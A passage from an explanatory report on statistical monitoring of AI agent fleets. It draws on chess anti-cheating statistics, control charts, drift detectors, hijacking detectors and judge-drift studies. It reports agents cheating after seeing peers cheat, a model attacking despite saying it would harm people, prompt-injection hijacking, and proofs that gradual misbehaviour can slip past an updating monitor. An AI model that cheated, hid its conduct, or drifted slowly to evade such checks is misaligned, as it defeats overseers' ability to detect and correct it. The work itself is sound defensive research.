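The best move has an exponent of 1, and worse moves have higher exponents. Suppose a position has three reasonable moves with exponents of 1, 2 and 3. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so they are 54%, 30% and 16%. For a stronger player the exponents might be 1, 3 and 5, which gives 64%, 26% and 10%.

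The expected number of times a player matches the engine is the sum of the best-move probabilities over all the positions in the player's games. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the actual number of matches exceeds this expectation. Regan runs millions of trials on artificial players at every rating level to check that z-scores for honest play follow the bell curve. An office could similarly run its monitor on approved clerks' logs that it had kept out of the reference and count the false alarms.

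The full test takes hours of computing per game, so a tournament can't run it on everyone. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* describes, for tournament arbiters, a screening stage that can report on every player within an hour of the games finishing. It compares each player with the broad average for their rating. A player rated near 2100, for example, should match the engine on about 50 moves in 100. The screening stage then converts the result to a scale on which 50 is expected and the standard deviation is 5.

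An honest player has about a 1-in-30,000 chance of reaching a score of 70, but FIDE's prize-giving events produce nearly 100,000 player records a year, so about three honest players a year should reach it by chance. In 2023, Regan's screening found a score of 75 from a player rated in the 1400s who won only 4 points out of 9. By the bell curve, a score that high should occur about once in 3.5 million records. The player may have matched the engine through extraordinary luck, but raw screening scores may also produce more extremes than the curve predicts. Regan says only the full test is suitable for judging anyone.

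A full test most often finds an innocent explanation, which is that the player faced positions where the best move was unusually easy to find. Suppose a 2100-rated player matches the engine on 65 moves in 100, which is three standard deviations above the average in the screening. If such a player would find the best move 95% of the time in 40 of the positions, where it was obvious, and 40% of the time in the other 60, the expected number of matches is 38 + 24 = 62. The standard deviation is about 4, so the z-score for 65 matches is only 0.7.

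A records office could make the same correction with a model that predicts what its clerks would do with each record. The model would predict many deletions for a backlog full of duplicates, so an agent that made them wouldn't look suspicious.

### What a z-score proves

Regan treats a z-score of 2.5 as the lowest that adds strong support to other evidence, and 5 as enough to justify a judgment on statistics alone. The reason for such a large gap is the base rate. Regan puts cheating at about 1 in 10,000 players in person, or perhaps as many as 1 in 5,000, and about 1 in 50 online. If every cheat reached the score in question, the probability that a player with that score had cheated would be:

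| z-score | Chance for an honest player | In person (1 in 10,000 cheat) | Online (1 in 50 cheat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 in 161 | 1.6% | 77% |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 7% | 94% |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 76% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 99.7% | over 99.99% |

*Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) uses a target of 99.5% confidence, or a 1-in-200 chance of a wrong decision. For in-person play, only the last row of the table reaches that target. Under the cost rule, the target treats convicting an honest player as 199 times as bad as letting a cheat go. A company deciding whether to inspect an agent would usually consider a missed problem worse than an unnecessary inspection, so it has no reason to copy the chess thresholds.

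The table is too favorable to the test because a cheat who uses the engine for only a few moves may never get a high score. If only 10% of in-person cheats reach a z-score of 4, the table's 76% falls to 24%. Regan argues in his 2022 slides that missed cheats leave the odds unchanged, since a less sensitive test also gives fewer honest players high scores. This seems doubtful for a fixed z-score, which is defined by how rarely honest players reach it.

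Other evidence can make up for a low z-score. Suppose 1,000 players a year leave a switched-off phone in a bag under their chair and it rings anyway. Regan calculates that an honest player to whom this happens and who also has a z-score of 4 will turn up only about once in 31.5 years. The argument fails if officials choose the extra evidence after seeing the score. Few players with high scores wear green sneakers, but that has nothing to do with cheating, and anyone who checks enough such details will find a rare one. For the same reason, the office should write down its list of suspicious acts, such as turning off a log, before it sees which agents have set off alarms.

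The comparison between chess players and agents has a severe limit. A person can play chess beyond human ability only with outside help, so cheating is the only plausible explanation, besides chance, for a player's very high z-score. An agent with such a score may simply be better at the job than people are, which may be its purpose.

Chess also has the advantages of a complete list of legal moves and an engine that can evaluate each one far better than the players can. If the office had similar tools for clerical work, it would evaluate the agent's actions directly instead of comparing them with the clerks' actions.

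Honest improvement can cause false alarms even in chess. Official ratings froze during the pandemic while young players kept getting better, so the model's predictions, which were based on their old ratings, were too low. Regan says estimating these players' true skill has been his main scientific role since then. An office that keeps comparing an improving agent with last year's approved record has the same problem, and it doesn't have thousands of other improving agents from which to estimate normal improvement.

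### Alarms that go off together

The estimate of 27 false alarms a day assumes that each chart's limits match the data's real variation, which they may not if actions depend on one another. Earlier, the office calculated a sigma of 9.7 deletions a day by treating 2,000 actions as independent. If the agent deletes duplicates in batches of five, the daily count varies more than twice as much and will fall outside the limits roughly one day in five. A fleet of 10,000 such agents would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day.

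Regan illustrates dependence with an insurer that expects 10 of 100 similar homes to flood. If the homes are next to one another, the expected number is still 10, but one storm may flood all of them. Chess moves are more like homes spaced far apart. The dependence between them fades quickly within a game, so Regan lowers z-scores by only 10–15%. Even this small correction matters for extreme results. Lowering a z-score of 5 by 15% gives 4.25, which honest players reach about 37 times as often as 5. For the records agent, the simplest correction is to measure sigma from the variation between whole days in the reference period, because that variation already includes the effect of the batches.

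Tracking more metrics produces more false alarms. If each agent has ten independent charts, 2.7% of agents, or 267 across the fleet, will have at least one false alarm on a given day. Widening the limits from 3 to 3.64 sigma brings that number back to 27. If the ten charts mostly measure the same thing, their false alarms tend to occur together, so the limits don't need to be this wide.

Combining metrics into one score avoids the multiplication, but only if the company knows how they are related. For two equally weighted metrics,

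combined z = (z₁ + z₂) / √(2 + 2 × correlation)

Regan gives a formula for combining z-scores from independent metrics, such as the quality of a player's moves and the player's pattern of clicks on a chess website. Two scores of 3.5 combine to 4.95, which an honest player would reach about once in 2.7 million times. If the metrics have a correlation of 0.5, the combined score is 4.04, which an honest player would reach about once in 37,000 times. An agent's deletion rate and its number of staff complaints might well be correlated. If so, treating them as independent would greatly overstate the evidence.

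Many agents in a fleet also run on the same model, so an update can change their behavior all at once. If an update harmlessly raised every agent's deletions by one sigma, false alarms would rise from 27 a day to about 230 and stay there until someone reset the charts. If it raised deletions by three sigma, about 5,000 agents would set off alarms every day.

Chance variation in the average of 10,000 independent agents is a hundredth of the variation in one, so the fleet average can reveal a shift of even 0.05 sigma in all of them. The company could then compare each agent with the others on the same day, but this removes any change they share, including a harmful one. If an update made every agent willing to delete old complaints, each would look normal compared with its peers. The company therefore needs to track the fleet average as well as compare agents with each other, and someone has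 to read logs whenever the average moves.

Shared models also change what a base rate means. A base rate of 1% could mean that 100 of the 10,000 agents are misaligned at any given time, or that there is a 1% chance that all of them are. In the second case, the table of precision at the start of this section doesn't help, because the company gets either no correct alarms or about 8,000 a day.

Misconduct can spread between agents too. Vaid ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An alarm that multiplies the odds of cheating by 12 would raise the probability from 2% to 20% for an agent whose neighbors are honest, and from 44% to 90% for an agent with a cheating neighbor. After confirming one case, the company should therefore lower its threshold for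 every agent that could have seen the offender's work.

Correcting the first agent that cheats may not stop others from cheating. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of others' work, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. If the records agents share notes, the office should correct the agent that wrote the bad example and also remove the example from the notes.

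### Tired reviewers

The cost rule assumes that every investigation is equally good, but people who see too many false alarms stop looking carefully. The best evidence concerns permission prompts, which are requests for a person to approve an agent's next action. These prompts resemble low-precision alarms because nearly all the requested actions are harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked with the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one prompt asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

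Anthropic published these figures to argue for its automated reviewer, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic's usage data still fit the same pattern. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People apparently pay attention when a decision matters and the answer isn't almost always yes.

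Reviewer fatigue can make a more sensitive alarm catch fewer misaligned agents. Suppose one person reviews all the alarms from the fleet of 10,000. A three-sigma limit on increases gives about 14 false alarms a day and flags the misaligned agent 80% of the time. A 2.5-sigma limit gives about 62 false alarms a day and flags it 91% of the time. If the reviewer recognizes 17% of real cases at the lower workload and 5% at the higher one, the overall chance of catching the agent falls from 14% to 5%. A dedicated investigator would surely do better than someone clicking through prompts, but past some point, more alarms would make any investigator catch fewer misaligned agents.

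One remedy is to have software examine alarms before people do, much as Regan's full test follows the screening. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system. A fast classifier, instructed to block an action when in doubt, checks each potentially risky action. A slower classifier then reasons about the actions the first one flags. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. If 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, adding the second stage would raise the share of blocked actions that were dangerous from 1% to 17%.

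The miss rates are based on only 52 real dangerous actions, so the 17% represents about nine of them. Anthropic's second stage only reasons further about the same information, whereas Regan's full test adds new information about the exact positions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before a human response. The first uses activation probes to look for signs of misalignment in a model's internal computations, and later layers include an agent that investigates.

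The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much work each one causes. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way to do the task. The system stops and turns to a person only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session. A records office could let its agent recover from a blocked deletion in the same way, but an alarm about a month of drift takes more work to resolve because someone has to read the month's log.

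## Tests of drift monitors on language-model agents

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran five drift detectors on long conversations with language models. A control chart needs a reference period of normal behavior and a measurement that changes when something goes wrong, but these conversations often provided neither.

### Losing count over 100 turns

The models had to track a budget, the stock in several warehouses, the contents of laboratory containers or a chain of project milestones. Each dialogue lasted 100 turns. At every turn the user reported events, such as a delivery or a correction, and asked about the current state. A program computed the exact answer.

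Şenol gave 30 of these dialogues to each of three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, and adjusted the difficulty to each model's ability. The questions stayed equally hard in the 12 stationary dialogues, while the difficulty changed at one or two scheduled turns in the other 18.

All three models answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns, 25–31% in turns 6–20 and about 10% after that. Accuracy also fell to 10–14% in the stationary dialogues with easy questions, so harder questions were not the cause. When Şenol replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the current state, the models got 82–86% of the late questions right. The summary removed both the long transcript and the models' own earlier mistakes, so the experiment can't show which of the two lowered accuracy.

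An operator without the correct answers would have to watch other signals. Şenol tested three. Stability is how similar the model's replies are when it answers the same question several times. Consistency is how often the final answers in those replies agree. Coherence is the absence of contradictions between one step of the reasoning and the next. For GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data on all three, they changed like this:

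| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Between turns 6 and 15, the model's answers became more consistent while its accuracy halved. A model that has lost track of a delivery can give the same wrong count, such as 60 crates in a warehouse instead of 40, in nearly the same words each time it is asked. Consistency did fall, but too late to be a warning.

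### Detectors without a normal period

The five detectors were CUSUM, Page-Hinkley, EWMA, DDM and ADWIN. For each one, Şenol looked for the most sensitive threshold that raised an alarm in no more than 5% of stationary dialogues. An alarm counted as a detection if it came within 33 turns of a scheduled change in difficulty.

This procedure failed with the full transcript. Accuracy collapsed in the stationary dialogues too, so in most set-ups no accuracy threshold could keep false alarms down to 5%. The decline in accuracy began at the first turn, within the period meant to define normal behavior. Detectors on the other signals caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes.

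A reference from outside the conversation would avoid this problem. A clerk with a notepad can presumably still count crates at turn 60, so a comparison with clerks would show that the model could not, however early its decline began. Şenol did not make this comparison.

The dialogues with correct summaries were a fairer test of the detectors, because accuracy there fell only when the questions became harder. Şenol developed rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. A CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A rule based on coherence flagged 11 of the 18 changes with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also flagged 6 and 3 of the 12 stationary dialogues, respectively.

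The monitor's design was partly to blame. It needed 20 turns to fill its averaging window and then ignored the next 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol therefore tried a CUSUM without this delay, which used the first 30 turns as its reference, again with thresholds from GPT-4o-mini:

| | Changes caught by accuracy | Changes caught by coherence | False alarms from coherence | Coherence alarm came first |
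|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 7 |

The last column counts only dialogues in which both signals raised an alarm. The accuracy chart performed well apart from its false alarms, which ranged from none in 12 stationary dialogues with GPT-4o-mini to 3 in 12 with Llama. Of the two signals, an operator could monitor only coherence without knowing the answers, and it missed more than half of the changes in every model. With Llama, the coherence alarm typically came 27 turns after the accuracy alarm.

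One of the detectors, ADWIN, never raised an alarm. Şenol traced this to a missing term in the code, and correcting it did not change the conclusions. Since a broken detector and a steady agent can both result in no alarms, Şenol recommends showing that a detector can fire on records of the intended length before treating a lack of alarms as evidence that an agent is steady.

Stronger models than these were available in 2026. Even the benchmark's hardest questions were too easy for a newer open model, Gemma 4 31B, so current leading models may well keep count for much longer than 20 turns. A stronger model could still start to fail during its own reference period if the work is hard enough for it.

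### The smallest drop a monitor can detect

Even a perfect signal may need more data than one conversation contains. Şenol derives a lower limit for a monitor that averages recent right and wrong answers and raises an alarm when the average falls too low. If it may give a false alarm 5% of the time and must catch a real drop 80% of the time, then

smallest detectable drop = (1.645 × σ₀ + 0.842 × σ₁) / √(number of answers)

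Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the values of √(p × (1 − p)) when p is the accuracy before and after the drop, respectively. The first term allows for chance variation before the drop, and the second for chance variation after it.

Suppose accuracy starts at 80%, so that σ₀ is 0.4, and the monitor averages 20 answers from one dialogue. If accuracy falls to 56%, σ₁ is about 0.5, and the formula gives (0.658 + 0.418) / 4.47, or 0.24. That matches the assumed fall from 80% to 56%, so 24 percentage points is the smallest drop this monitor can reliably see. Pooling several dialogues at the same turn provides more answers:

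| Dialogues pooled | Answers in the average | Smallest drop, one check | Smallest drop, 67 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 120 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 360 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The last column is for a monitor that checks at every turn from 34 to 100 and splits its 5% false-alarm allowance across the 67 checks. Halving the detectable drop takes about four times as many answers, because the drop shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Detecting a fall from 80% to 79% with a single check would take about 10,000 answers, or 500 dialogues.

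The bound assumes independent answers and covers only this simple kind of monitor. In simulations of the detectors actually used, a single dialogue was enough to detect only accuracy drops of about 0.5. Six dialogues were enough to detect a drop of 0.2, and 18 were enough for 0.1. The scheduled changes in the real dialogues lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3, so most single dialogues were unlikely to reveal them.

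When Şenol pooled six real dialogues at a time, a CUSUM on accuracy detected all three kinds of scheduled change with both Llama and Gemma. It also raised one false alarm in four stationary groups. Two stationary groups per model are too few to verify a 5% false-alarm rate, because a model with no false alarms in two groups could still have a true rate as high as 78%.

Pooling also works only when many conversations go wrong at once. If accuracy falls by 0.5 in one of 18 conversations, the pooled average falls by less than 0.03, which is below the limit in the table. Pooling more conversations would not help with a signal such as stability, which moved in the wrong direction.

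### Asking the same questions every six months

A monitor can also give the agent the same questions at intervals and compare the answers. If the records office always asks about the same 100 sample records, a backlog full of duplicates cannot cause a change in the agent's answers.

In *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bridgeford and Helm (2025) built 99 agents, each designed to answer as a particular member of the US Congress. Every agent used the same small language model, Ministral 8B, along with that member's Twitter posts. For each question, the agent retrieved the two most relevant posts written up to a given date and answered in the first person. Bridgeford and Helm asked 100 questions about public health, 100 about politics in general, and 100 about candy and chocolate. They repeated this for 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, collecting 25 answers to each question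 for each date.

The test turns the answers into embeddings, averages the 25 for each question, and places each agent at each date on a map where similar sets of answers lie close together. An agent's change is the distance it moves between two dates. To check whether this distance is larger than chance would produce, the test repeatedly shuffles the agent's answers between the two dates and measures the distance again. It reports a change if the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

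The largest changes in the public-health answers came in the two years after COVID-19 began. The correlation between the size of the changes and their closeness to that period was 0.51 for public health, 0.34 for politics and 0.01 for candy, and only the public-health correlation was statistically significant. Because the posts about public health had changed for a known reason, this is good evidence that the test can detect a real shift.

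But the agents changed on all three topics, including candy. A monitor that treated every significant change as a problem would have flagged agents that had nothing wrong with them. The control topics showed how much the answers changed for ordinary reasons, which made the result interpretable. The office could do the same by asking its agent about records it should never touch, as well as about old complaints.

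The test also reported a change 5–10% of the time in simulations where nothing had changed, although its target was 5%. For 99 agents, that is between 5 and 10 false alarms per comparison. A variant that uses separate answers to draw the map and measure the distance has a false alarm rate close to 5%, but detects slightly fewer real changes.

Bridgeford and Helm compared each agent with its own earlier answers, and their test does not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Most of the changes in this experiment were ones a user would want. An agent meant to speak for a politician in 2021 that still answered as the politician would have in 2019 would have passed a drift test while misrepresenting the politician. The agents also only answered questions, so the experiment did not test how they act. An agent that gives the right answer about deleting a complaint may still delete one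 at work, much as Mythos 5 attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath, whose definition of drift as degradation appeared earlier, proposes combining many signals into one score, the Agent Stability Index. It has 12 measures in four groups:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 30% | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
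| Tool use | 25% | Which tools the agent chooses; their order; the settings it gives them |
| Coordination | 25% | How often agents agree; messages needed to hand over a task; whether each agent keeps to its role |
| Behavioral boundaries | 20% | Variation in answer length; new kinds of error; how often people intervene |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable. The first 20 interactions serve as the reference. The index then covers windows of 50 interactions and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

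This weighted average can hide a serious change. Suppose an agent suddenly uses different tools, in a different order, with different settings, so that all three tool measures fall to zero. If the other nine stay at 1, the index is exactly 0.75, which is not low enough to trigger an alarm. If only the choice of tools changes, the index falls to about 0.92. The response-consistency group could make this worse by giving high scores to an agent that keeps giving the same wrong answers, as GPT-4o-mini did when it lost count.

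The evidence for the index comes from a simulation. Rath modeled 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance, and projected that drift would cut the rate of successful tasks from 87.3% to 50.6% and raise human interventions from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. These numbers depend on how the simulation makes agents degrade, so they can't be used to estimate how often real agents drift or how much harm it does. The rise in interventions is also partly circular, because interventions are one of the 12 measures used to classify an agent as drifting.

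The 12 measures are a reasonable list of things to log, but an office would have to observe its own agents to learn which ones change when something is wrong. The simulation provides no reason to adopt the weights or the 0.75 threshold.

### The shape of an agent's tool calls

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, recorded 656 runs of Claude Sonnet, Opus and Haiku to test tool use as a signal. Its researchers measured how many tools the agent called, in what order and with how much variety. They built their baseline from clean agent runs rather than human work. Every run the monitor flagged on well-defined tasks involved misbehavior, but the same signal was unreliable on vague tasks.

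A well-defined task, such as merging 40 listed duplicates, can be done in only a few sensible ways, so an unusual sequence of actions stands out. If the instruction is to tidy up the archive, two well-behaved agents may do quite different things, which makes an unusual sequence harder to spot.

About 30% of the misaligned runs looked normal until the researchers compared the agents' outputs. For example, in the records office, an agent that merges duplicates but always keeps the wrong copy would call the same tools as an honest one.

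These results come from a summary of a conference talk, and Datadog does not appear to have published a fuller account. The reported 100% precision is hard to assess without the number of runs the monitor flagged, which the summary omits. If the monitor flagged 30 runs and all 30 were bad, the true precision could still be as low as about 90%.

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) provides a partial check on the idea by examining the tool calls of coding agents fixing real software bugs. Repeated searching in loops was common and was associated with failure. But a preference for typed commands over dedicated tools mainly reflected the software around the model, and agents that skipped a formal check at the end succeeded more often than others. Harder tasks also had longer runs and more failures, so a long run could be a sign of a hard task rather than a bad agent. The study measured whether agents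 fixed the bug, which is more a question of competence than of alignment.

### Hijacked agents and unfamiliar tools

The most thorough measurements of false alarms concern a different fault, hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that an agent that reads them works for the attacker instead of the user. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed 11 evaluations of detectors for such attacks and other anomalies. In the test samples that contained both good and bad runs, the share of bad runs ranged from 16% to 86%, which is surely far higher than an office would see.

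They then trained their own detectors. One was based on which tools the agent called and on simple features of its behavior, such as the length of the run. It had an AUROC of 87.9%, but if 2% of runs were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct.

That precision depended heavily on which harmless runs were in the test. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs, but 39% of harmless runs designed to be hard to tell from attacks. Precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all the hard kind. Datadog's perfect precision could also depend heavily on which clean runs were used.

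New tools caused more false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, to imitate an agent whose tools the detector had never seen, the detector flagged 66% of harmless runs, up from 19%. A neural network that read the sequence of tool calls flagged 74%, up from 5%. An office that gives its agent new tools can therefore expect to recalibrate its monitor. Training the network with some tool names hidden kept its false alarm rate between 5% and 7%.

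None of the trained detectors transferred to a second benchmark, where their AUROCs were between 47% and 52%. A detector that read the full text of each run scored 99.9% on the benchmark it had trained on and 52% on the other. When Abbasi and colleagues trained it on the second benchmark instead, it scored 99.6% there by learning patterns that came from how the dataset was built. A search for five fixed phrases would have scored 99.8%, because those phrases appeared in nearly all the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones.

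AlignmentCheck, a monitor with no such training, did better. It asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 4% of harmless runs on the second benchmark. If 2% of runs were hijacked, about a third of its alerts would be correct. On the first benchmark, the unchanged monitor flagged 31% of harmless runs, and only about one alert in 19 would be correct at the same hijacking rate. A false-alarm rate measured on one benchmark can therefore be badly wrong for another.

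### Drift in the judge

Many companies have a language model grade their product's answers and raise an alarm when the grades fall. But the provider may update the grading model without notice, so the grades can fall even if the product hasn't changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) keeps 200 answers that people have already rated and regularly has the grading model grade some of them again. Since the answers and the human ratings stay the same, a shift in the gap between the model's grades and the human ratings must come from the grading model.

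Li tested three ways of watching that gap on streams of 1,200 items, using two datasets of rated answers. The real change was a switch from one version of Google's Gemini to another that graded slightly more generously:

| Method | False alarms with no change | Caught the new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test, repeated at every observation | 75% and 67% | 73% of streams in the first dataset |
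| Page-Hinkley, with thresholds set on 60 streams without change | 8% and 3% | 8% and 40% |
| Betting-based detector | 3% in the first dataset | 97% and 83% |

The first row shows a test at the 5% level, which Li calls the industry standard. Its false-alarm rate justifies the extra mathematics in the betting-based detectors described earlier. Some of its apparent successes were luck, because it raised the alarm before the change in 16 of 60 streams from the first dataset.

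The human-rated answers have to be re-graded often enough. In a test with an artificially harsher judge, Li used only 50 of them and re-graded one after every 20 items. In 48 of 60 streams, the main monitor reacted first and attributed the change to the product, although only the judge had changed.

### Letting the monitor choose what to watch

All these monitors track signals chosen in advance. The monitor in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) can change which signal it tracks as data arrive. Before each new observation, it uses past data to propose a feature that may have become more common, and bets on it. It wins the bet if the new observation has more of that feature than the average in a fixed set of earlier examples, and loses if it has less.

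If edits seem to have become more common, the records office's monitor can bet on them, as the imaginary gamblers described earlier bet on deletions, even if nobody thought of edits beforehand. The monitor can change what it bets on at any time without raising its expected winnings when the agent's behavior hasn't changed, provided it chooses each bet before observing the next action and never uses the fixed examples to choose.

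The fixed examples only estimate the normal average, so the false-alarm guarantee becomes exact only as their number grows. In experiments, 30 examples were enough to control false alarms well. On three real streams of text and images, including data from an AI system that writes clinical notes, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate. When a change was simple enough to describe in words, the fastest monitors used features proposed by a language model, and the operator could also use those features to see what had changed. The theory assumes that observations are independent, but an agent's successive actions rarely are.

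*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a company's drift detector that compares the user's prompts, rather than the agent's actions, with written examples of good and bad practice. The paper reports an AUROC of 83% on real coding sessions labeled by another language model. The detector could warn that a request resembles past trouble, but it would give a normal score if an agent responded to an ordinary request by deleting an archive.

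None of these tests compared an agent's actions with those of people doing the same job. Li's human ratings come closest, but they are people's opinions of finished answers, used to check the judge. The false-alarm rates in these studies therefore apply to monitors that compare agents with other agents, with their own past or with a written standard. A monitor based on the clerks' logs could do better or worse, so the office would have to measure its performance.

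## Slow change, hidden conduct and agents that adapt to the monitor

An office can set a monitor's reference limits once, using data from an approved period, or keep re-estimating them from recent data. An agent that is supposed to learn will eventually move outside fixed limits, even if it does nothing wrong. Updated limits shift with the agent's behavior, even when that behavior gets worse.

### Agents that learn from one another

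*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared the two kinds of reference in a simulation. Five GPT-4o-mini agents each had their own store of answers to the same 50 questions. Forty of the answers never changed, and the other ten, like today's weather, changed from time to time. In each round, every agent asked another agent five questions and could save the replies.

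Some agents saved a reply only if they had no answer yet. They soon got only about 20% of the changing questions right, no better than guessing. Agents that kept saving new replies and favored recent ones did much better. Learning improved the agents' work but also kept changing their behavior.

Helm and colleagues monitored the group with the method that Bridgeford and Helm had tried on simulated members of Congress. It maps agents by how similar their answers are. They reduced each round's map to one number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. With a fixed reference from rounds 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated false alarms afterward. When the reference instead always covered the latest 200 rounds, the number stayed mostly within the limits.

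They then made one of the five agents give the others a false stock answer. When it started doing so suddenly, the updated chart raised several alarms in a row, and the other agents' accuracy dropped sharply but partly recovered. When the false answers built up gradually, the limits moved with them and the chart raised few alarms, even though the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and settled at a lower level than after the sudden change.

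Helm and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times, replacing the language model with a simple program to save money. Gradual change set off fewer alarms whether the limits were at two, three or five sigma. At five sigma, the chart hardly distinguished gradual change from no misconduct.

They also simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents and applied the chart to a sample of 100. In one set-up, 100 bad agents spread the false answer to the stores of 57% of the others, and the chart raised no more alarms than in matching runs without bad agents. Some of these comparisons rest on only a handful of alarms. The simulated agents also saved what they heard without checking it, and agents that looked things up would presumably spread fewer false answers.

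### How an updated reference absorbs a change

Suppose the records office updates its chart from the last 30 days, and the agent's deletions jump from 100 a day to 130 and stay there. On the first day, the center line is still 100 and the upper limit is 129. Each new day at 130 then replaces a day at 100 in the 30-day window, which raises the center line. It also widens the limits, because mixing old and new days increases the measured variation.

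| Day of the new behavior | Center line | Upper limit | Chance of an alarm that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 129 | 54% |
| 2 | 101 | 134 | 32% |
| 4 | 103 | 143 | 9% |
| 7 | 106 | 153 | 1% |
| 16 | 115 | 169 | Below 0.01% |
| 31 | 130 | 159 | 0.1%, as before the change |

The chart has about a 78% chance of raising an alarm in the first week. If it doesn't, it probably never will. A chart with a fixed reference would keep a 54% chance of raising an alarm each day, so it would almost certainly raise one within the week.

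Helm and colleagues prove that the alarm rate returns to normal once the new behavior fills the window. By then all the data have shifted by the same amount, so the latest point is no more sigmas from the center line than it was before the change. Their description of the earlier period omits that the shift also widens the limits, so it overstates how long a large shift stays visible. With three-sigma limits, even a jump to 1,000 deletions a day would reliably set off an alarm on the office's chart for only the first three days. The office can avoid this by keeping any day that sets off an alarm out of the reference until someone has explained it.

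A CUSUM chart has the same weakness if its reference is updated. Suppose deletions rise by one sigma, to about 110 a day. With a fixed reference and the usual allowance of half a sigma, the sum grows by half a point a day on average until it passes the threshold of 5. With a 30-day updated reference, the daily gain shrinks as the center line rises. The sum gains about 3.3 points in the first two weeks and then drifts back down, so it reaches 5 only if chance variation pushes it up. Helm and colleagues point out that the updated reference causes this weakness, not the statistic. A fixed reference restores the CUSUM's sensitivity, but the sum will then also include changes from ordinary learning.

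A longer window keeps a change visible for longer but adjusts more slowly to legitimate learning. A very short window also causes more false alarms because it estimates the center line and sigma poorly. By Helm and colleagues' formula, a 30-day window with three-sigma limits produces a false alarm on about 0.6% of normal days, more than twice the standard 0.27%.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

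Helm and colleagues' main theorem concerns charts with an updated reference. They prove that a group with enough misbehaving agents can reach any amount of harm below a certain ceiling while changing so gradually that the chance of an alarm stays arbitrarily close to the false-alarm rate. The theorem shows that such a path exists, but not that a real agent would find it.

The proof assumes that:

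- the charted values are normally independent, come from one unchanging distribution and are rarely extreme
- the expected effect of the false answers on the group is proportional to their number, up to a limit
- this effect becomes more predictable as the number of misbehaving agents grows
- rarer false answers move the chart less from one round to the next

The first assumption is odd, because a system whose normal behavior never drifts doesn't need an updated reference. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation violates it, and say that a longer proof would cover data with some dependence over time. They also don't derive their assumptions about the effect of false answers from how agents behave.

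In a companion result for charts with a fixed reference, most later points fall outside the limits if the environment changes and agents properly adapt by more than those limits allow. An operator choosing between the two charts must therefore either accept alarms when agents properly adapt or miss some gradual harm.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can avoid both problems against every adversary, but they have not proved this or specified the "regularity conditions" under which it would hold. The conjecture is very plausible for a monitor that uses only the one number they chart, since harmful and harmless changes can produce the same values. A monitor with other information might avoid both problems. In the simulation, the researchers could see the harm by checking the agents' answers against the correct ones.

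Helm and colleagues drew the map from all rounds at once. A real-time chart would have to draw it from an early reference period and keep it fixed, and an agent that misbehaved during that period would distort everything measured afterward. Their misbehaving agent also followed a preset course, and they did not test one that reacted to the monitor.

### A limit on every detector

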